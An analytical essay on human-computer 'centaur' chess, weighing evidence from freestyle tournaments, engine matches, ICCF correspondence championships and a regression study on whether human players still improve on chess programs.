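Titles depend on a few games, but the moves themselves provide a larger sample. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared 850 freestyle performances with 849 by programs playing alone in the same years. A performance was one entrant's play in one event, with at least 100 moves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he had Stockfish 4 examine the positions to a fixed depth and calculated three measures for each performance:

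- the percentage of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice
- the average error per move, meaning how much worse the chosen move was in Stockfish's judgement
- the same error scaled to the evaluation, because players make larger errors when one side is well ahead

Freestyle entrants took 85 of the top 100 places for matching moves, including 8 of the top 10. They came out slightly behind the programs on the two error measures.

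Regan traced the difference to the testing group CEGT, whose matches supplied half of the program performances. CEGT's programs made smaller errors than programs in the other computer competitions. Part of CEGT's advantage may have come from thinking time, since each side in the matches he highlighted got two hours for its first 40 moves, while freestyle entrants had 45 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus 5 to 30 seconds a move.

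A team that usually finds the best move but occasionally blunders can also score well on matching and badly on error. Mouse slips and time trouble would produce that pattern, though we can't tell from Regan's figures whether they did. Matching is an imperfect measure of strength, because a team gets no credit for choosing the move Stockfish ranks second, even when it is as good as the first.

Using Stockfish 4 to judge the moves addressed a weakness in Regan's 2010 study. That study had used Rybka 3, and many freestyle teams had consulted earlier versions of Rybka, so their moves might have matched Rybka 3's for that reason alone. Stockfish 4 came out in 2013, and only an ancestor of it existed during the tournaments. It rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, less than the players had, but Regan argues that it could still compare the overall quality of play, much as a net can compare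 the density of particles in two bodies of water even if most of them slip through.

A more serious problem for the question of human control is that the 850 performances come from all freestyle entrants, including programs that played with nobody choosing their moves. These programs made up about a sixth of the entrants in the second tournament and half in the sixth. The study therefore compares freestyle tournaments with computer tournaments, and can't separate the human-program teams from the unattended programs they played against.

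### What the people may have added

Much of the human work took place before the games. In the first round of the fifth final, Nielsen gave up a rook for a bishop on move 26, and his opponents at first wondered whether his mouse had slipped. He had been aiming for that position, and his preparation ran to move 34. His opponents resigned three moves later. In *Freestyle Chess*, Nickel (2007) ranks opening preparation and chess knowledge ahead of hardware and software, but Williams's team said that its opening book had not decided any of its own games.

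Preparation could also explain why unattended programs did better in qualifiers than in finals. They came first in the qualifiers of the second, fourth and sixth tournaments but never won a final. Finalists knew whom they would face and could prepare for them, which can be easy against a program with a fixed opening book. Luck is another possible reason. Whoever comes first in a field of 100 after eight games has probably been lucky, and will tend to do less well in the next event even if nobody prepares for them.

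Some teams did outplay programs after the opening, by exploiting the horizon, the limit on how far ahead a program searches. In the first round of the sixth final, Flyingfatman, playing White, made a move that Mission Control's opening book did not cover. Three moves later it moved a bishop to c7, starting an attack that worked only because it could give up a rook for a knight six moves after that. Mission Control typically searched about 21 single moves deep, but its search found the sacrifice too late, and it resigned after move 26. Nickel credits the bishop move to a short "interactive analysis", in which a person plays the first few moves of a line on the screen and has the program search again from there. The program can then search further along that line than it could from the original position.

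In the qualifier for the fifth tournament, Nielsen exploited another known weakness of the programs. Rybka and most others misjudged endgames with only kings and pawns when those endgames were still several moves away. In a position that looked like a draw, he searched for such an ending and found a winning line. His opponent then made the mistake that allowed it. None of the programs he tested recognised the key move within a reasonable time. A human override should help in positions like this.

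Teams with a person at the board did not always spot such chances. In the fourth qualifier, Zor_Champ at first missed a winning pawn breakthrough, which the spectators' programs also missed. It shuffled its pieces for more than ten moves before finding the idea at move 100. It was short of time, and it isn't certain that a person was choosing its moves.

Using several programs at once may also have helped. ZackS compared Shredder with Fritz, and Xakru used Rybka, Shredder and Loop. But it wasn't essential, since Nielsen won the fifth tournament with Rybka alone. He ran one copy on a fast computer to find the best line and another on a slower computer to show two to four alternatives, so he could compare moves without slowing the main search. He argued that a player who knows one program's faults well may gain little from adding a second.

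Hardware explains less of the results. Hydra failed against home computers in 2005, and Mission Control's 32 processors didn't win the sixth final. Hardware still mattered when teams were otherwise close. Nielsen qualified for the fourth final on average equipment, but believed he would have had little chance in the final without the faster computer Rajlich lent him. More machines also meant more work, and a Czech team with four people and six computers was constantly at risk of time trouble.

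All these explanations concern very small differences in score. The winners of the fourth, fifth and sixth finals each finished half a point ahead. If ten equally strong teams played a nine-round final in which 60% of games were draws, the variance of one game's score would be 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, so the standard deviation of a team's score over nine games would be √0.9, or about 0.95 points.

The run of centaur titles is also less striking than it sounds, because most finalists were centaurs. If Zor_Champ counts as one, centaurs made up 7 of the 8 teams in the last stage of the first tournament, 5 of 8 in the second, 8 of 10 in the fourth and 6 of 10 in the sixth. The third and fifth finals had no unattended programs. If every finalist had been equally likely to win, centaurs would have had about a 26% chance of winning all six tournaments (7/8 × 5/8 × 8/10 × 6/10).

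## The freestyle tournaments of 2014 and 2017: the human advantage shrinks

Prize money for freestyle chess became scarce after the PAL/CSS series ended in 2008. Ozymandias (2019), the username of the Spanish player Juan Molina, counts only three sponsored tournaments worth mentioning in the following decade. The time control in one of them, in 2010, was too short for teams to finish their games. The chess server InfinityChess ran the other two, the Freestyle Battle of 2014 and the Ultimate Challenge of 2017, each with $20,000 in prizes. Centaurs and unattended programs competed in both, so the results give some idea of what people could still add as programs improved.

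### Centaurs against programs in 2014

The Freestyle Battle ran from February to April 2014. Thirty invited players each played all the others once, with 90 minutes per game plus 15 seconds a move. Arno Nickel, who had also reported on the earlier series, directed the tournament. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) describes the first 18 of the 29 rounds. Before each round, entrants chose whether to play as centaurs, entering every move by hand, or to let a program play by itself from an opening book they had prepared. Sixteen always played as centaurs and nine usually did. Three usually let programs play by themselves, and two always did.

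In those 18 rounds, centaurs and unattended programs played each other 96 times. The centaurs won 24 games, drew 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53½ to 42½. They averaged 0.557 points a game, equivalent to a lead of about 40 Elo points.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly and others have reported this result as 53 wins for centaurs and 42 for programs. Those figures are the points each side scored, with the half points dropped. The misreading barely changes the centaurs' share, but it hides the draws, which made up more than three-fifths of the games.

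The 40-point rating lead is a rough estimate. The centaurs finished 5½ points above an even score over 96 games, and with this many draws, luck typically shifts the total by about 3 points either way. If the two sides had been equally strong, one or the other would have finished at least 5½ points above even in about one of every 15 sets of 96 games.

The centaurs also had White in 54 of the 96 games, which helped them because White won 29 of the 37 decisive games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. Giving the two colours equal weight lowers their average to 54.4% and their lead to about 31 Elo points.

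The centaurs won 24 games, 20 of them with White. Nickel concluded that their advantage lay mainly in exploiting a good opening and almost vanished without one. He may be right, since preparation had mattered in the earlier tournaments too, but the split by colour alone is weak evidence. The programs also won mostly with White (9 of their 13 wins), and a side that was slightly better in every phase of the game would do the same.

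The centaurs' results also varied from program to program:

| Opposing program | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaur score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, several versions | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

Cryptic was a private program sponsored by the player who had won the second PAL/CSS tournament as Zor_Champ. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran it on computers with at least 16 processor cores, while the most common computers in the field had four or six. The centaurs scored 38½ out of 66 against everything except Cryptic, a lead of about 58 Elo points, but they had no lead against Cryptic. Thirty games are too few to be sure of this difference, but it suggests that a person's help was worth no more than a faster computer.

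Hardware may have favoured the centaurs in the other games. Entrants usually had two computers, and a centaur could consult both during a game. The unattended programs also had some human help, because their owners had prepared the opening books. Several of those owners were regular centaurs who left a program to play alone only when they had other obligations. The 96 games therefore test the value of having a person involved during play, along with any extra computers that person used, but not the value of much of the human preparation.

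Anson Williams and his helpers won the tournament with 20½ points out of 29, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Alvin Alcala of the Philippines scored 19½ and Uwe Märtens of Germany 19. Entrants could change mode every round, so the final table is a less reliable measure of the value of human control than Nickel's count.

### What a person gained and lost at the board

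Nickel listed the strengths and weaknesses he saw in these games. Centaurs were more flexible and better at choosing a promising strategy, often as early as the opening. They could aim for positions that the opposing program was known to play badly, and share the analysis among several computers or helpers. They could also compare programs that disagreed, which had become more useful since around 2008, when Rybka was far ahead of its rivals. Of the 21 entrants who told Nickel what they used, 18 named Stockfish, 14 Houdini and 12 Komodo.

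Most of the centaurs' weaknesses involved time. A centaur uses part of its clock time to operate the programs, and a team of several people also needs time to coordinate. An unattended program plays its book moves at once and gains 15 seconds for each, so a 20-move opening adds five minutes to its clock. It also keeps analysing while the opponent thinks. Nickel noted that this uninterrupted search sometimes found key moves that centaurs had underestimated or missed. Centaurs also misread evaluations and made operating mistakes.

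A game from round 9 shows how a centaur could miss a win by trusting the programs. Erdogan Günes, playing Black against another centaur, William Fuller, had to choose his 34th move. He could continue his attack with a queen check on h4, or move a rook to a4 and exchange pieces to reach an endgame. Several programs rated both moves as roughly level. Günes chose the endgame, which was equal. The check would have won, but only through a rook sacrifice whose benefit came about ten moves later.

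On an ordinary four-core computer, Nickel tested how long various programs took to rank the check first. Stockfish took three minutes, Rybka five, Komodo seven and Fritz eleven. Houdini took 80 minutes even to rate it as very slightly better for Black. Fuller's copy of Komodo found the check during the three and a half minutes that Günes spent on his move, perhaps because it had earlier analysis in memory. When Nickel entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute.

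Nickel thought that Günes had put too much faith in the programs. Günes needed only to suspect that an attacking move the programs rated as level deserved a longer look, then play it out on the screen and let a program search from there. He didn't need to judge the position better than the programs could. The same kind of interactive analysis had beaten Mission Control in 2007. A person who directs the search this way can add something without playing a move that all the programs reject.

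### Mouse slips and other operating errors

In *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders*, Molina (2014) listed 15 of the tournament's 435 scheduled games whose results had little to do with the quality of the chess. In five of them, he judged that a fault had clearly changed the result. In the other ten, one side already had an advantage, though not a decisive one.

Seven of the 15 were mouse slips or wrongly entered moves. One player put his queen on g4 when he meant to capture on h4, and lost a game he should have drawn. Another entered a queen move that allowed checkmate. An entrant called Sunnytown twice resigned positions Molina thought were still playable, once because he was short of time and assumed he had blundered. Programs had faults too. Molina blamed two results on software bugs, and an unattended copy of Stockfish ruined its position just after leaving its opening book, with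 a move nobody could reproduce.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much entry errors hurt the centaurs' results. The 30 players made 870 appearances in the 435 games, and roughly 720 of these (about 83%) were by centaurs. Seven entry errors is about one per 100 centaur appearances. If each error lost half a point, the average loss was 0.005 points a game, or between 3 and 4 Elo points. This was small compared with the centaurs' lead over the programs, but it mattered more to individual players. After Molina corrected for the 15 games, a different player was in third place, and the top two were only 20 and 30 Elo points ahead of him.

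### Nakamura's games with Rybka

Nakamura's match with Stockfish in August 2014 was a different kind of test, because the program helping him was much weaker than Stockfish. In two of the four games he could consult Rybka 3 on a 2008 MacBook. Stockfish ran on an eight-core Mac Pro. Each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and Stockfish had no opening book or endgame tablebases, according to the organiser's announcement, *Nakamura vs Stockfish, public match 8/23* (2014). In the other two games Nakamura had no help, but he played White and Stockfish started without one of its pawns.

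Nakamura drew the first assisted game comfortably with White and lost the second. *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* (Klein, 2014) reports that Nakamura, playing Black in the second game, kept the position closed for more than a hundred moves and seemed to have shut out every attack. On move 115 he advanced a pawn to f5, which left holes around his king, and he resigned on move 147. He later explained that he had advanced the pawn because Rybka's analysis showed White preparing an attack, with an advantage of nearly a pawn.

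His mistake was therefore to follow a program's advice rather than override it. The program was weaker than his opponent, and in the blocked position waiting might have held the draw. In the two games without Rybka he again drew one and lost one, so Stockfish won the match 3–1.

Klein put Rybka about 200 rating points below Stockfish. By the Elo formula, a program that far behind would score 0.24 points a game on average, or about half a point from two games. Nakamura and Rybka together scored half a point. The slow MacBook should have lowered Rybka's expected score, and Stockfish's lack of an opening book should have raised it. The result gives no sign that Nakamura added much.

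Another grandmaster, Daniel Naroditsky, had tried something similar a month earlier. In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, Naroditsky (2014) wrote that he had expected a significant advantage in the opening because Stockfish had no opening book. He also hoped that moving the pieces around on his own computer would make up for Stockfish's faster and deeper calculation. By move 15 of the first game, he realised he had been wrong on almost every count. He lost that game, and the Chessprogramming wiki gives the match result as 3½–½ to Stockfish.

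### 2017: a program finishes first

The Ultimate Challenge ran from April to May 2017. It used the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar scores in each round, so a large field can compete without everyone having to play everyone else. Entrants could again switch between centaur play and letting a program play unattended.

A program called Zor won. The best centaur, a German player using the name Thomas A. Anderson, came third. He wrote in the forum discussion *$20,000 ICUC* (2017) that he placed third only because of the tie-break. Molina wrote that another entry, Soloman, had tied for first, so all three apparently finished with the same number of points.

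The most detailed breakdown is Molina's reconstruction, which he posted in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* while playing in the tournament. The table shows the seven best performances after 20 rounds among entries with at least 18 games in one mode, ranked by the performance ratings he calculated.

| Entry | Mode | Points | Draws | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zor | Program | 11½ of 20 | 85% | 2600 |
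| Soloman | Program | 11½ of 20 | 85% | 2594 |
| Thomas_A_Anderson | Centaur | 11 of 20 | 90% | 2589 |
| EtaoinShrdlu | Centaur | 11 of 20 | 90% | 2588 |
| Regina_H.Milch | Centaur | 10½ of 19 | 89% | 2587 |
| Deepthroat | Centaur | 11 of 20 | 90% | 2578 |
| Ozymandias (Molina) | Program | 9½ of 18 | 94% | 2577 |

Nobody in the table had lost a game, by Molina's count. The best program, Zor, had three wins and 17 draws, and the best centaur, Anderson, had two wins and 18 draws. Zor's extra win may be partly due to the pairings. After 12 rounds, Molina noted that Zor had faced two opponents rated more than 200 Elo points below it, and that the second had repeated the first one's losing opening line up to move 26.

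Molina changed some results to get these figures. He left out forfeited games. When a mouse slip or lost connection decided a game, he counted it as a win if the winner was already clearly better, and as a draw otherwise. This is reasonable for comparing how well the entrants played chess, but it makes the centaurs look better as teams than they were, because mouse slips come from having a person enter the moves. He also checked only games that somebody had won, and left one game as a draw although he knew a player had thrown away a clear advantage by mistake.

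The server's labels showing who had played as a centaur were also unreliable. Molina found eight games with the wrong label and corrected them using the server's original database. He later wrote in *$20,000 ICUC* that the organisers had deleted all the labels after he pointed out the errors, which would make his count hard for others to check.

His table also shows how some of the same entrants did in each mode. Nine of them played at least four games as centaurs and at least four with an unattended program. Together they scored 47½ out of 94 as centaurs (50.5%) and 43½ out of 84 with programs (51.8%). By Molina's performance ratings, which allow for the strength of the opposition, four did better as centaurs and five with programs. The entrants chose when to switch, so this isn't a controlled experiment, and a gap of 1.3 percentage points could easily be luck. Still, there is no sign here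 that taking over from the program helped them.

### When nearly every game ends in a draw

About 67% of all games in the 2014 Freestyle Battle were draws, and Molina put the rate at 89% in 2017. So many draws limit how large a lead can be. If 89% of the games between centaurs and programs were draws and the centaurs won all the rest, they would score 55.5%, a lead of about 38 Elo points, which is no larger than their lead in 2014.

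Thomas Zipproth, who developed the opening book Cerebellum, explained the change in *$20,000 ICUC*. From about the end of 2015, he could find a defence to almost any difficult opening position by adding lost games and critical lines to his book and having programs analyse them. The exceptions were very closed positions, some endgames, and fortresses, in which the weaker side sets up a defence that the stronger side can't break. These came up too rarely to matter much. He wrote that most wins in the Ultimate Challenge came from errors in opening books or from games against a small group of weak entrants.

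Some of the weakest entrants played mostly as centaurs. In Molina's table, Sunnytown scored 6½ out of 18 as a centaur and Olivierevan 6 out of 18, while most entries scored close to half. Slow computers could explain part of this, but having a person in control did not keep these teams from losing at a time when an ordinary unattended program drew almost every game.

Because there were so few wins in 2017, accidents influenced the placings much more than in 2014. A mouse slip that turned a draw into a loss lost a player half a point, which was the whole gap between Zor and Anderson after 20 rounds in 2017. Zipproth warned that mouse slips, lost connections and missed games would "dominate the engine results" unless players avoided them.

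Accidents in other people's games also affected the rankings, because the organisers separated players with equal scores partly by adding up their opponents' points. A weak program called IronMan played only a few games, but its results counted towards the tie-breaks of everyone it had played. Anderson's first-round opponent left the tournament straight after their game, and Anderson complained that the game then added nothing to one of his tie-break scores. He thought quirks like these might have cost him thousands of dollars.

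The players disagreed about what people still contributed. Jef Kaan, a Dutch correspondence player, believed he did better as a centaur. He could use his own opening analysis, and he thought Stockfish still had positional weaknesses. At critical moments he looked at several programs' evaluations and picked an aggressive move that one of them recommended and that matched his sense of where an attack might work. Molina replied that in both of Kaan's wins, the opponent had played the opening badly.

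Molina agreed that a centaur was still better than a program, but called the gap "negligible" and the choice between them more a matter of style than of strength. Anderson's comments fit this view. He enjoyed certain centaurs' games because their moves were not simply the programs' first choices. If several moves lead to a draw, a person can choose among them without changing the result.

Patrik Schoupal, who played as EtaoinShrdlu and was one of the best centaurs in Molina's table, went further, writing in *$20,000 ICUC* that programs could now draw by themselves and that people could no longer suggest anything the programs hadn't already found. He was thinking of giving up such tournaments because he no longer enjoyed them.

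In December 2017, *The Age of the Centaur is Over*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, declared that the human "now adds absolutely nothing" to such teams. The post was responding to AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish, a match between two programs playing without human help. AlphaZero's strength made it less likely that a person could help, but the match did not test whether one could. Schoupal's opinion deserves more weight because he had spent years trying to improve on the programs' moves and had every reason to want to succeed.

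The 2017 results can't show whether the centaurs had a tiny advantage or none. With 89% of games drawn, it would take more than 500 games between centaurs and programs to distinguish a lead of 10 Elo points from no lead with reasonable confidence. The tournament had 781 games in total, and many of them were between two centaurs or two programs.

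## Correspondence chess: human choice with days for every move

Centaurs in freestyle chess lost strength mainly through time pressure, and correspondence chess removes most of that pressure. Players used to send their moves by post and now mostly enter them on a server. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), which runs the world championship, normally gives each player 50 days for every ten moves, plus 45 days of leave a year, according to *Report of the World Tournament Director* (Staroske, 2025). A finalist plays 16 games at once, which means about three moves a day if every game moves at full speed.

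The ICCF's 2026 rules require every rated event to allow computers. A person still submits each move, so every entrant can play as a centaur, a human-computer team.

### Nickel against Hydra

In September 2004 Arno Nickel, the correspondence grandmaster who later reported on the freestyle tournaments, began two games against Hydra, a computer with purpose-built chess chips. Each side had 20 days per game plus two days a move. Nickel won both games by May 2005 and drew a third, for a total score of 2½ to ½ (Chessgames, *Arno Nickel*). His over-the-board rating has never passed 2128, the level of a good club player. Later in 2005, Hydra outclassed Michael Adams, one of the world's best grandmasters, who played it over the board without a program to help him (van den Herik, Nunn and Levy, 2005, *Adams outclassed by HYDRA*).

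Nickel had time to consult chess programs and databases, and he said in an interview with Lutzenberger, *Adams can beat Hydra*, that correspondence players had full access to both. Nickel's notes to the second game, published as *Hydra - Hydra*, include analysis that two members of a public computer-chess forum had made with Shredder 8, though it is unclear whether he saw it before he moved.

Nickel chose the opening of that game with his opponent in mind. Hydra had already met his usual defence in a practice game, so he switched to the French Defence, which people had seldom tried against computers and which tends to produce strategic positions. The game reached a level endgame with a bishop against a knight, and Hydra offered a draw on move 39. Nickel refused because he thought spectators would rather see the remaining problems solved. Hydra's next move made the draw harder to hold, and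 on move 42 it missed the only move that would still have drawn. Nickel gained half a point by refusing the draw, without having to find a better move than a program could.

In the first game, which Nickel annotated in *Nickel - Hydra*, Hydra let him establish a knight in the centre that it could not drive away, and then made several moves without a clear purpose. Nickel told Lutzenberger that once the machine chose a wrong plan in a quiet position, deeper calculation did not correct it. Hydra had days for each move, but in most of the critical positions it played no better than it would have in a tournament game.

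If Hydra was stronger than the programs Nickel used, as its reputation suggested, he and his programs together were stronger than either alone. But three games are a small sample, and nobody tested his programs against Hydra without him.

### The world championship since 2020

Before computers, correspondence finals had clear winners. Hans Berliner won the fifth with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. The last three finals have gone very differently:

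| Final | Dates | Games finished | Draws | Title |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32nd | June 2020 to October 2022 | 136 | 119 (87.5%) | Jon Edwards, on tie-break |
| 33rd | November 2022 to August 2025 | 136 | 126 (92.6%) | Shared by ten players |
| 34th | Since December 2024 | About 57 of 105 by August 2026 | All | Undecided |

Wins by better play were even rarer than these draw rates suggest. Steffen Bock lost 13 of the 17 decisive games in the 32nd final, according to the forum post *32nd ICCF WC statistics*. A contributor to the US Chess forum discussion *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of those losses with Stockfish and found the final positions level, so Bock probably lost them for reasons other than chess. Of the 120 games that didn't involve Bock, 116 were draws. Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws, and he writes in *Artificial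 intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of the wins came from a clerical error.

In November 2023, all 55 finished games in the 33rd world championship final had been drawn. Uri Blass predicted in the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* that the only win might come from a player miscopying a program's move, and another contributor added that someone might withdraw. Ten days later the former world champion Aleksandr Dronov died. Six of his opponents had already drawn with him. The other ten received wins, which were the only wins of the tournament, as Tani (2025) reports in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*. Those ten shared the title, and the other six missed it because they had already finished their games with Dronov.

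The ICCF could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part in the 34th final, and started it with 15. By August 2026 they had finished 54% of their games, all of them draws, according to Tani's 2026 report, and the ICCF had postponed the next final to 2027. A contributor to the Lichess forum thread *ELO rating* counted 136 draws and one decisive game in the 2024 Candidates' Tournament, one stage below the final. The loser of that game had played a move outside the program's top five.

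### Rules for separating players who all draw

Since January 2026, adjudicators have decided the unfinished games of a player who dies during an event, provided the player had made a move and had not already lost a game on time. Under that rule, adjudicators would probably have declared Dronov's games drawn. All 17 finalists would then have tied on points and on every standard tie-break: number of wins, the strength of the opponents they had scored against, and results against one another. ICCF rules also require more than half the possible points for most prizes, promotions and titles. Read literally, this requirement would leave the 34th final without a champion if every game is drawn.

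Organisers can now use a different first tie-break, the "prediction criterion". During a chosen stretch of the game, each player must submit a guess at the opponent's reply along with every move. A correct guess earns a point. If the game is drawn, the player with more of these points gets one tie-break point, which goes to Black if the two players have the same number. The ICCF suspends the requirement for a plus score in its own events that use this system. The German federation BdF announced an open tournament with it in October 2025. The criterion will separate the players, but it rewards predicting what the opponent's program will recommend, and whether the opponent will follow it, more than finding better moves.

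A second proposal is to score draws differently according to material. In *Not all draws are the same* (2025), Nickel puts the draw rate in many correspondence tournaments at about 98%, compared with 89% in the 2017 Ultimate Challenge. He organised a tournament of 13 leading players, starting that November, to test a tie-break scoring system by the Slovenian physicist Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0, a draw in which one side has more material scores 3–1, and any other draw scores 2–2. One reader objected that the side with less material sometimes has the better position, and that players would stop making sacrifices.

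The third change is to the starting position. In September 2025 the ICCF began a trial of "Unbalanced Openings" with two sections of seven players, all rated above 2500. The openings come from the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a competition for programs playing without human help, which uses lopsided positions for the same reason. The ICCF has also created a world championship in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions.

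### What the champion says he added

Edwards had very powerful computers but denies that they decided the 32nd final. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he describes his new opening moves and long manoeuvres as "computer checked but human inspired and directed". He argues that programs are weakest at long-term planning when the pawns are fixed, especially as the opening turns into the middlegame.

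Edwards's clearest example is a win against Carlos Cruzado Duenas. A standard book on the opening gave castling as White's only move, and the programs of the time also preferred it because it leads to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards judged that Black could blockade that endgame and draw. He moved a rook to b5 instead and reached a different endgame, which he won on move 77. That win was far too many moves away for the programs to calculate. If Edwards is right about the blockade, overriding them gained him half a point.

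Against Evgeny Lobanov in 2017, Edwards prepared a bishop move that appears at first to lose a piece. A program that searches only a short way ahead rejects it. The move relies on a bishop sacrifice four moves later, and once Edwards had the idea, his programs confirmed it. He directed the search and did not need to overrule its result. Freestyle teams used the same interactive analysis, but they had minutes for it instead of days.

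Both wins came before programs with neural networks took over correspondence chess. Edwards later ran his old games through the newer programs and found serious errors in almost all of them. He now thinks the main hope left for people may be to exploit small advantages by manoeuvring for a long time behind fixed pawns.

Edwards tried this in the 32nd final against Sergey Osipov. He picked an opening that Osipov had handled inaccurately before and that would keep the pawns fixed. He planned to make Black advance a pawn step by step from b6 to b3, then line up both his own rooks on the g-file, which he thought would overwhelm Black's position. By move 71 the pawn had reached b5. Edwards believed he could force it one square further, but that would take more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules would then let Black claim a draw. He changed plans, and the game ended in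 a draw on move 119.

If Edwards judged the position correctly, he had found a winning plan that his programs had not, and the tournament table doesn't show it. But Osipov might have held the position anyway. Nobody can tell from the score which is true, and the same problem affects the whole record of recent finals.

### What the draws leave open

The draws do show that human control weakens play very little at this pace. Every opponent in a final could use a program to exploit a serious mistake, yet all of the roughly 183 games that players finished in the last two finals were draws. Blass assumes that all the players check their intended moves with Stockfish. A player who does so can choose freely among moves that keep the draw and reject bad overrides before playing them.

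The results also limit how much the finalists can differ in strength. If 1.6% of such games had a winner on average, 183 draws in a row would still occur about one time in 20. Even if the stronger side won all the games with a winner, its average lead would be about 6 Elo points.

Neither point settles whether a finalist plays better than a program left alone, because all the finalists have a person choosing the moves. If each person contributed equally useful ideas, the contributions would cancel out and the games would be drawn. The games would also be drawn if everybody copied the program's first choice. The draws don't show that play is perfect, either. Many experts have long believed that chess is a draw if neither side errs, but *The future of chess*, a 2023 symposium report, still lists this as an open question. If the experts are right, a side can make many small inaccuracies and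 still draw.

An invented example illustrates how a balanced starting position can hide the benefit of a person's help. Suppose a side wins if its advantage is at least 1.0 on Stockfish's scale at a given late point in the game. Between two equal programs, the advantage at that point averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.3, so each program wins about one game in 2,300. If a person's ideas add 0.2 to one side's advantage, its chance of winning rises only to about 0.4%, and it would take more than a thousand games to notice. If the same two sides started from a position already worth 1.0 to the assisted side, the person's help would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 75%, a difference that a few dozen games would reveal.

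A proper test would therefore pit a person using a program against the same program alone, with equal hardware and the same number of days. They would start from lopsided openings and play each one twice, with colours reversed. The openings would need to be near the border between a draw and a win. Harvey Williamson, who is playing in the ICCF's trial, wrote in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) that 99% of its games would not be draws. If he is right and the favoured side wins nearly every time, we will learn as little from the results as from a tournament of draws.

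The trial also has only human entrants, as does Nickel's tournament with Rutar's scoring. Both may show that some people use their programs better than others, but neither includes a program playing alone for comparison. Nickel's match against Hydra did have a centaur play an unattended program with days for every move, but the two sides used different programs and hardware. TCEC's programs could provide the missing comparison by playing the trial's openings at the ICCF's pace, with a person entering the moves but not choosing them.

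## Which human skills help a team

Jon Edwards credits his correspondence results to chess ideas that his programs lacked. But the two amateurs who won the first freestyle tournament as ZackS had ordinary club ratings. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov concluded from their win that a weak player with a machine and a "better process" was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong player with a machine and an inferior process.

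### One tournament and an undefined word

The claim rests on one team's results in one event, and ZackS never won the series again. Kasparov does not define "process" and mentions only the winners' skill at "coaching" their computers to look very deeply into positions. Anyone could copy ZackS's procedure for dividing the work among computers, but the team also relied on knowledge of its programs, gained through long experience, that another player could not acquire quickly.

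The claim is also hard to test as stated, because the only evidence that the grandmasters had an inferior process is that they lost. A fair test would be to give the same written procedure to some strong players and some weak ones. If the weak players who used it beat the strong players who didn't, Kasparov would be right.

Kasparov's own match with Topalov is some evidence that programs reduce the value of chess skill. Kasparov beat Topalov 4–0 in rapid games without programs, but a month later, when both played with programs at León, they drew 3–3. He wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games are very few, though, and in the same article he attributed the early success of strong players against Hydra to "human strategic guidance", which is a chess skill.

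### Do good chess players make good centaurs?

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, studied the question in a much larger sample. In 2017 they collected the official centaur and program tournaments from the databases of three sets of organisers, including those of PAL/CSS and InfinityChess. They identified the entrants, many of whom had used aliases, and kept those who belonged to FIDE, the international chess federation. Then they added the same people's ordinary tournament games from 2000 to 2017. The final sample had 112 players from 39 national federations, in 3,281 tournaments. The players' average rating was slightly above 1800, and their programs' was 3155.

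For each kind of game, the researchers fitted a model called a multinomial logistic regression, which estimates how various factors change the odds of winning rather than drawing:

log(P(win)/P(draw)) = a + b × (player's rating) + other factors

A second equation does the same for losing rather than drawing. The other factors include the opponent's rating, the player's colour and age, the time control and the year. If b is zero, a player's rating makes no difference. The table gives the estimates of b, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least that far from zero if the true value were zero.

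| | Ordinary games | Centaur games | Program games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of games | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Player's rating, effect on winning | 0.0048 (<0.0001) | 0.0001 (0.80) | −0.0208 (0.60) |
| Player's rating, effect on losing | −0.0040 (<0.0001) | −0.0009 (0.04) | −0.0273 (0.78) |
| Past results in the format, effect on winning | | 0.0216 (0.0001) | 0.0366 (0.76) |
| Past results in the format, effect on losing | | −0.0084 (0.15) | −0.4232 (0.04) |

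The last two rows come from a second version of the model, which adds a score based on the person's past results in that kind of tournament.

In ordinary chess, an extra 183 rating points (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of losing by about 16. In centaur games, the same rating advantage had no measurable effect on the chance of winning, but scoring one standard deviation higher on past centaur success raised it by 7.6 percentage points.

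Programs probably made ratings matter less by removing most of the mistakes. Krakowski and colleagues used Stockfish 10 to judge the moves. Unusually bad moves were 0.16 times as common in centaur games as in ordinary games, and unusually good moves were 0.42 times as common. Draws made up 39% of ordinary games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of program games.

The researchers concluded that programs had made traditional chess skill obsolete in these tournaments and that a new skill in working with programs had replaced it. They saw this new skill as unrelated, or even negatively related, to chess skill.

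### How far the evidence goes

Higher-rated centaurs did lose less often, so "obsolete" is too strong a word for chess skill. Krakowski and colleagues call the effect negligible, at 0.01%, but that figure is for a single rating point. Over 183 points it is about 2 percentage points, compared with 16 in ordinary chess. When they also accounted for the program's rating, which they knew for 499 of the games, the estimate strengthened from −0.0009 to −0.0016 (p = 0.009). That would lower the odds of losing rather than drawing by about a quarter for every 183 points. A further analysis suggested that chess skill had at most a trivial effect, so the benefit is probably small, but the tables don't support treating it as zero.

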